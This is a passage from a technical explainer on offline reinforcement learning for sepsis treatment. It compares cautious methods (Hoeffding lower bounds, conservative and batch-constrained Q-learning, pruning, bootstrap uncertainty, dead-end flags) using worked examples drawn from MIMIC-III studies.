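ICU-Sepsis requires more than 20 records. The table shows how much raising that minimum would help in the severe state from earlier, where 40% of patients survive with the usual treatment and 30% with a rare dose. It assumes that each rare dose has exactly the number of records shown and that ties go to the usual treatment.

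| Records per rare dose | Chance that one rare dose looks better | Chance that at least one of eight looks better |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 76% |
| 20 | 11% | 62% |
| 50 | 5% | 32% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% |

With eight rare doses, 20 records of each are still far too few. In practice, a higher minimum would also remove some of the eight, which lowers the risk further but leaves fewer doses to choose from.

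Requiring a minimum number of records for each action can itself cause undertreatment if the program defaults to no treatment when no action qualifies, as the AI Clinician did. Suppose doctors treated patients in a rare, severe state 60 times, using 15 dose combinations four times each. No combination would reach the minimum of five records, so the program would recommend withholding both drugs from patients whom doctors always treated. Raising the minimum to 20 would leave more states with no qualifying action. Defaulting to the clinicians' most common action would avoid the problem.

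### Lower confidence bounds

Pessimism means lowering an action's estimated value more when less data supports it. In the simplest version, described by Yin and colleagues, the program subtracts a multiple of each estimate's uncertainty from the estimate and picks the action with the highest result. Each result is a lower confidence bound, meaning that the action's true value is unlikely to fall below it.

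Hoeffding's inequality gives one way to calculate the deduction. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the average of n independent records exceeds the true average by more than t with a probability of at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this probability to 5% and solving for t gives

score = observed survival − √(ln 20 / 2n) ≈ observed survival − 1.22/√n

| Treatment in the severe state | Observed survival | Deduction | Score |
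|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, 160 survivors of 400 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Rare, 3 survivors of 5 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Rare, 4 survivors of 5 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Rare, 5 survivors of 5 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Q-learning now picks the rare dose only if all five patients who received it survive, which happens 0.24% of the time when the dose's true survival rate is 30%. With eight such doses, the chance of a wrong choice falls from 76% to about 2%.

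The deduction would also have changed the comparison that Ji and colleagues examined, at least if the program ranked treatments by survival. The rare dose, with six survivors out of six, would have scored 0.50, and the common treatment, with 148 survivors out of 161, would have scored 0.82. The rare dose would have needed 48 survivors out of 48 patients to score higher.

This protection is weaker in severe states. Where 95% of patients survive the usual treatment, a rare dose that all five of its patients survived would still score much lower than the usual treatment. The same record would be enough to outscore the usual treatment in the severe state, because the usual treatment's score is so low there. The usual treatment may also have few records in that state. If eight of 20 patients survived it, its score would be 0.13, and a rare dose could outscore it with four survivors out of five.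 If there were eight rare doses, the program would choose wrongly 22% of the time.

A stricter deduction helps. The deduction must rise to 1.76/√n for the bounds of all 25 actions to hold at once with 95% confidence, and a treatment with five survivors out of five records is then no longer chosen. But the method also needs more records to recognise a better treatment. A rare dose with 60% observed survival needs about 22 records to beat the usual treatment under the original deduction and 38 under the stricter one.

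For a series of decisions, the program makes the deduction at every step before passing values back. In the earlier example, the severe state would be worth about −32, based on the usual treatment's score of 0.34. Treatment A would then be worth 14, and the program would correctly choose B.

In theory, pessimism's main advantage is that it needs less complete data. Yin and colleagues' guarantee requires records of the actions one best policy would take, but not of every alternative. Hoeffding's formula assumes the worst case, so they also recommend a smaller deduction that depends on how much the values of the recorded next states vary. But when all the records of a rare action lead to equally good states, the observed variation is zero, and the only deduction left is a small term proportional to 1/n.

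### Conservative and batch-constrained Q-learning

Two patients rarely have exactly the same measurements, so a neural network has no simple count of records for each state. Conservative Q-learning instead adds a penalty to the training loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible:

½ [Q(s,a) − r − γ max Q(s′,a′)]² + α [log Σ exp Q(s,b) − Q(s,a)]

The first part is the usual Q-learning error. In the second, a is the action doctors took, and the sum covers every possible action b. Log Σ exp Q(s,b) is close to the highest Q-value in the state, so minimizing the penalty pushes high values down and raises the value of the action doctors took. Here α sets the strength of the penalty, not the learning rate.

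If the values were in a table, the penalty would lower each one by

α × (p/π_b − 1)

where π_b is the share of clinicians' choices that went to the action. The probability p comes from converting the program's own Q-values into probabilities, with higher values getting larger shares. Suppose p is 50% for a rare dose with five records. In a state with 405 visits, clinicians chose the dose 1.2% of the time, so the deduction is about 40α. In a state with only ten visits, they chose it half the time and the deduction is zero, although the evidence is the same five patients. Conservative Q-learning therefore penalises actions that are uncommon relative to the alternatives, and it can miss noisy values in states with few visits.

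Batch-constrained Q-learning has a similar weakness. It allows an action only if

π_b(a|s) / (the share of the most common action in s) > t

and then picks the highest Q-value among the allowed actions. With t at 0.05, it would reject the six-record dose that Ji and colleagues found, because 6/161 is only 0.04. But if the most common action in a state has 12 records, an action with a single record passes. Even with t at 0.3, four records are enough. Both methods still took some unsupported actions on ICU-Sepsis.

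The diabetes study by Nambiar and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that conservative Q-learning can reduce a known hazard. One safety rule forbade starting a drug called an SGLT2 inhibitor in patients with poor kidney function. Where the rule applied, the double deep Q-network broke it 11.9% of the time, the conservative network 0.4% and doctors 0.2%. These rates don't depend on estimated survival. The conservative network's recommendations matched doctors' choices at 62.5% of visits, which probably explains why it seldom broke the rule, since doctors seldom did.

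For sepsis, most of the evidence shows only that cautious policies resemble clinicians' decisions more closely, as in the severity comparison by Kaushik and colleagues.

### Shortening the list of treatments

Shirali and colleagues tried removing poor treatment options before learning the final policy, using 20,912 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III. Their program first learns separate Q-values for survival and for short-term changes in the SOFA score and blood lactate, with a conservative penalty. It then draws many random weightings of these goals, samples an action for each weighting, and keeps all the sampled actions. The final policy learns from survival alone and can choose only from those actions.

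A rare action is not removed just for being rare. It stays if its values look good under some of the weightings, although the conservative penalty counts against it. The strength of the pruning is adjustable:

| Pruning | Actions left, out of 25 | How often the doctors' actual choice is among them |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 19.7 | 95% |
| Moderate | 11.6 | 83% |
| Strict | 4.1 | 49% |

The pruning mainly removed extreme doses and unusual combinations, such as little fluid with a high vasopressor dose. This could prevent some overtreatment of stable patients. But the sickest patients often receive extreme doses, and little fluid with a high vasopressor dose may suit a patient in shock who already has too much fluid. The SOFA goal may also penalize vasopressors, because starting one can raise the score. The study does not break down the removed actions by severity, so whether pruning makes undertreatment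 of the sickest more likely is unknown from its results.

Shirali and colleagues used weighted importance sampling to compare the methods on a scale from −100 to 100. The ranges cover three settings of each method.

| Method | Estimated value | Agreement with clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | 14 to 35 | 10% to 26% |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 31 to 51 | 37% to 43% |
| Conservative Q-learning with pruning | 32 to 66 | 11% to 22% |
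| Clinicians | 52 | n/a |

Strict pruning had the highest estimated value, but the estimates are imprecise, with standard errors between 12 and 26 points. Its 14-point advantage over clinicians is smaller than the advantage's standard error of 19 points. Conservative Q-learning without pruning scored below clinicians at every setting, so caution does not guarantee a high estimated value, let alone a good policy.

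### Showing doctors which scores are uncertain

A program can also leave the choice to the doctor and mark the options it has little data on. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) did this in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, using 21,189 stays from MIMIC-III, 200 patient states and 30 dose combinations. For each state, their program shows which doses it accepts, which it rejects and which never appear in the records.

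To measure uncertainty, they used the bootstrap. They drew patients at random from the records, with replacement, to form a new dataset, and relearned all the Q-values from it. They did this 100 times, which gave 100 estimates for each action. If an action has few records and their outcomes are mixed, its estimates vary widely, and many alternatives may be about as good.

The bootstrap works poorly when only a few patients received a treatment and all had the same outcome. Suppose six patients received a dose and all survived. Every resampled dataset that includes any of them also shows 100% survival, so the dose looks excellent and the estimate looks certain. The estimates may still vary if they depend on the patients' next states, but resampling cannot add a death that is missing from the records. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the bootstrap cannot detect coincidental associations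 in the training data.

The program also rejects treatments too easily. It rejected 69.9% of the choices clinicians had made, supposedly with 99% confidence. The statistical test treats the 100 bootstrap estimates for each action as if they were 100 separate observations. Running more repetitions would therefore make smaller differences significant, even with no new patients. A doctor who saw this display could wrongly conclude that the records had ruled out a reasonable treatment.

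### Ruling out treatments that lead to death

In 2021, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, used Q-values to identify treatments to avoid instead of the best one. A dead end is a state from which the patient will die whatever doctors do next. One network learns with a reward of −1 for death and 0 otherwise, without discounting. If its values are correct, −Q is the lowest achievable risk of death after a given treatment. The safety rule is

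probability of choosing a treatment ≤ 1 + Q

For example, if a treatment leads to death at least 80% of the time even with the best later care, a policy may choose it at most 20% of the time.

This method needs evidence that a treatment is harmful, so it cannot detect a harmful dose whose few recorded patients all survived. The Q-value of such a dose is close to 0, so the rule sets almost no limit on it. But in the severe state, a policy may choose the usual treatment at most 40% of the time. If the rule directly controlled treatment, the policy would have to use other doses at least 60% of the time, even if they were all worse. Fatemi and colleagues intend their system to warn doctors and say nobody should use it alone.

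The system was tested on 2,942 patients from MIMIC-III, 282 of whom died. A second network estimated the chance of recovery, and the system raised a red flag when both networks' values passed set limits. For patients who died, it flagged more than 12% of the treatments given 24 hours before death. The false-positive rate among survivors was 0.6%, but there were far more survivors. If these rates held for the whole test group, the system would flag about 34 patients who died and 16 who survived. A red flag at that point therefore suggests a high risk of death, but not that death is unavoidable.

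The flags also don't show that a treatment caused the deterioration, because doctors often raise doses when a patient is already getting worse. Both networks used double Q-learning, but Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that the networks probably still extrapolated beyond the data. Overestimated values would make the system miss more of the dangerous treatments. The researchers had not tested the system at another hospital or asked clinicians to review the flagged treatments.

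### Staying close to recorded patients

Yan and colleagues designed their 2025 system for cases where a series of ordinary doses leads to a condition that the records barely cover. A component they call a guardian identifies combinations of patient state and dose that resemble those in the records. The system searches for a good policy in a model of how patients change, with a limit on how often it may go outside these combinations. Other limits keep blood oxygen and urine output at safe levels.

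On 18,923 stays from MIMIC-III, the guardian raised agreement between clinicians and the policy learned in the model from near zero to 55%. The guarded policy's estimated mortality was 1.38%, compared with 6.32% for clinicians. Changing two treatments could not plausibly cut mortality by nearly four fifths, so most of the reduction is probably an error in the estimate.

Adding the guardian to conservative Q-learning raised agreement with clinicians from 79% to 91%, but estimated mortality also rose, from 4.86% to 5.53%. The increase in mortality is about as large as the variation between runs. Still, keeping a policy closer to the recorded treatments may not improve its estimated outcomes.

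*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses distance more directly. For each recorded combination of state and action, the program measures the average distance to the ten nearest others. The 30% with the smallest averages keep their full reward, and the rest lose more of it the more isolated they are. This can discourage unusual doses. But a very sick patient's measurements may be far from everyone else's, so the program could penalize even a standard treatment for that patient.

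On MIMIC-III, the penalty reduced overall agreement with clinicians from 68.7% to 64.2%, while agreement in the last steps of the record rose from 75.0% to 86.4%. With the penalty, the policy's actions had slightly higher Q-values than the clinicians' (a difference of +0.0138, compared with −0.0169 without it). The program computes those Q-values itself, so they can't show whether its advice is better, and the paper gives no survival estimate.

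A simulation allows a more direct comparison. In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) built simulated sepsis patients from individual MIMIC-III records and tested policies on ten of them. The training data came from a policy that had learned by trial and error on each simulated patient. The table shows average SOFA scores after 96 hours, where lower is better.

| Method | One policy for all patients | A separate policy for each patient |
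|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | 9.3 | 7.8 |
| Conservative Q-learning with a guardian | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| Policy that generated the data | n/a | 5.2 |

The guarded method did better than the ordinary network, but neither improved on the policy that had produced the data. That policy was hard to beat because it was trained on the same patients. The test supports using caution to limit the damage from offline learning, but a test on ten simulated patients provides little evidence about rare harms in real ones.

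### The case against caution

A rare treatment may be the right one. Suppose that in the severe state, a rare dose with five records has a true survival rate of 50%, compared with 40% for the usual treatment. A program that picks the treatment with the highest observed survival rate would recommend the rare dose half the time, but only 3% of the time with the 95% Hoeffding deduction.

In this case, caution would lower survival by 4.7 percentage points on average. If the rare dose's true survival rate were 30%, caution would raise survival by 1.6 points. The simple rule would therefore do better overall if more than about a quarter of rare doses were as good as the one in this case and the rest had a 30% survival rate. That calculation involves one rare dose at a time. The simple rule does much more harm when there are eight harmful doses to choose from, as in the earlier example.

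According to Yin and colleagues, the simple rule of picking the highest estimate does as well in the worst case as any method can, apart from minor factors, if the records cover every combination of state and action that a policy could reach. But its worst-case error depends on how common the rarest combination is, so if one is very rare, a program may need records from an enormous number of patients before the guarantee is useful.

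A treatment may also be common for bad reasons. In the diabetes records that Nambiar and colleagues used, doctors left treatment unchanged at 51% of visits where blood sugar was above target. The researchers suggest that short consultations or a lack of specialist expertise may explain this. A cautious program could learn the same habit. Sepsis guidelines have also changed since the MIMIC-III data ended in 2012, as Shirali and colleagues point out, and some actions that were rare then may be standard now.

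Nambiar and colleagues responded by resampling the training data so that uncommon actions appeared more often. In the strongest version, every action had the same number of records. Resampling weakens the conservative penalty on uncommon actions and gives their outcomes more weight. In diabetes, the share of above-target visits where the program recommended stronger treatment rose from 38% to 76%.

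In sepsis, the estimated value rose from 0.175 to 0.210 on a scale from −1 to 1. The standard deviations across three runs were 0.018 and 0.035, so the ranges overlap and the improvement may be due to chance. Weakening the conservative penalty gave a similar value of 0.203.

Resampling adds no new patients. In the strongest version for sepsis, the rarest action appeared almost 24 times as often as before, which would turn six records into about 142 copies. If a program counted each copy as a separate record, it would treat six lucky survivors as strong evidence for the action.

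However, the resampling gives more weight to actions that are rare in the whole dataset, even if they are common in some states. High vasopressor doses are uncommon overall but normal for patients in shock, so giving them more weight could reduce undertreatment of the sickest patients. It could also cause overtreatment of stable patients. The resampled policies did recommend the highest doses of both drugs more often, but Nambiar and colleagues do not report which patients would have received them.

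### Why confounding remains

None of these methods can correct for patient differences that are missing from the state. In the earlier example, withholding vasopressors was worse for every patient but looked better overall, with 50% survival among 50 untreated patients and 44% among 950 treated ones. The 95% Hoeffding deduction lowers the scores to 0.33 without treatment and 0.40 with it, so a pessimistic program correctly recommends vasopressors.

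With ten times as many patients and the same survival rates, the scores become 0.445 for withholding the drug and 0.430 for giving it, so the program now makes the harmful recommendation to withhold it. Pessimism had prevented this mistake only because the estimate from the smaller dataset was imprecise.

Requiring at least 20 records would allow withholding the drug in both cases. Batch-constrained Q-learning with t = 0.1 would rule out withholding at any sample size, but only because doctors rarely withheld the drug. If a confounded treatment were common, the same rule would allow it. Double Q-learning would not help either, because a second set of patients would show the same false advantage.

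Copying clinicians is only a partial solution, because it captures how often they chose each treatment in a given state but not why. Liu and colleagues note that clinicians who have better information than the program may achieve better results, even if the clinicians' policy has a lower estimated value.

The same researchers tried to reduce confounding by changing how they defined the states. Before sorting patients into clusters, they gave more weight to measurements closely related to treatment and survival, and added the previous 12 hours of treatment. Within the new states, patients with and without septic shock had received more similar vasopressor doses, which suggests that the states captured more of what doctors had considered. Some differences remained, and the learned policy still recommended the highest vasopressor doses less often than clinicians gave them. The method can use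 only what is in the records, so a doctor's unrecorded judgement that a patient was likely to recover would still distort the result.
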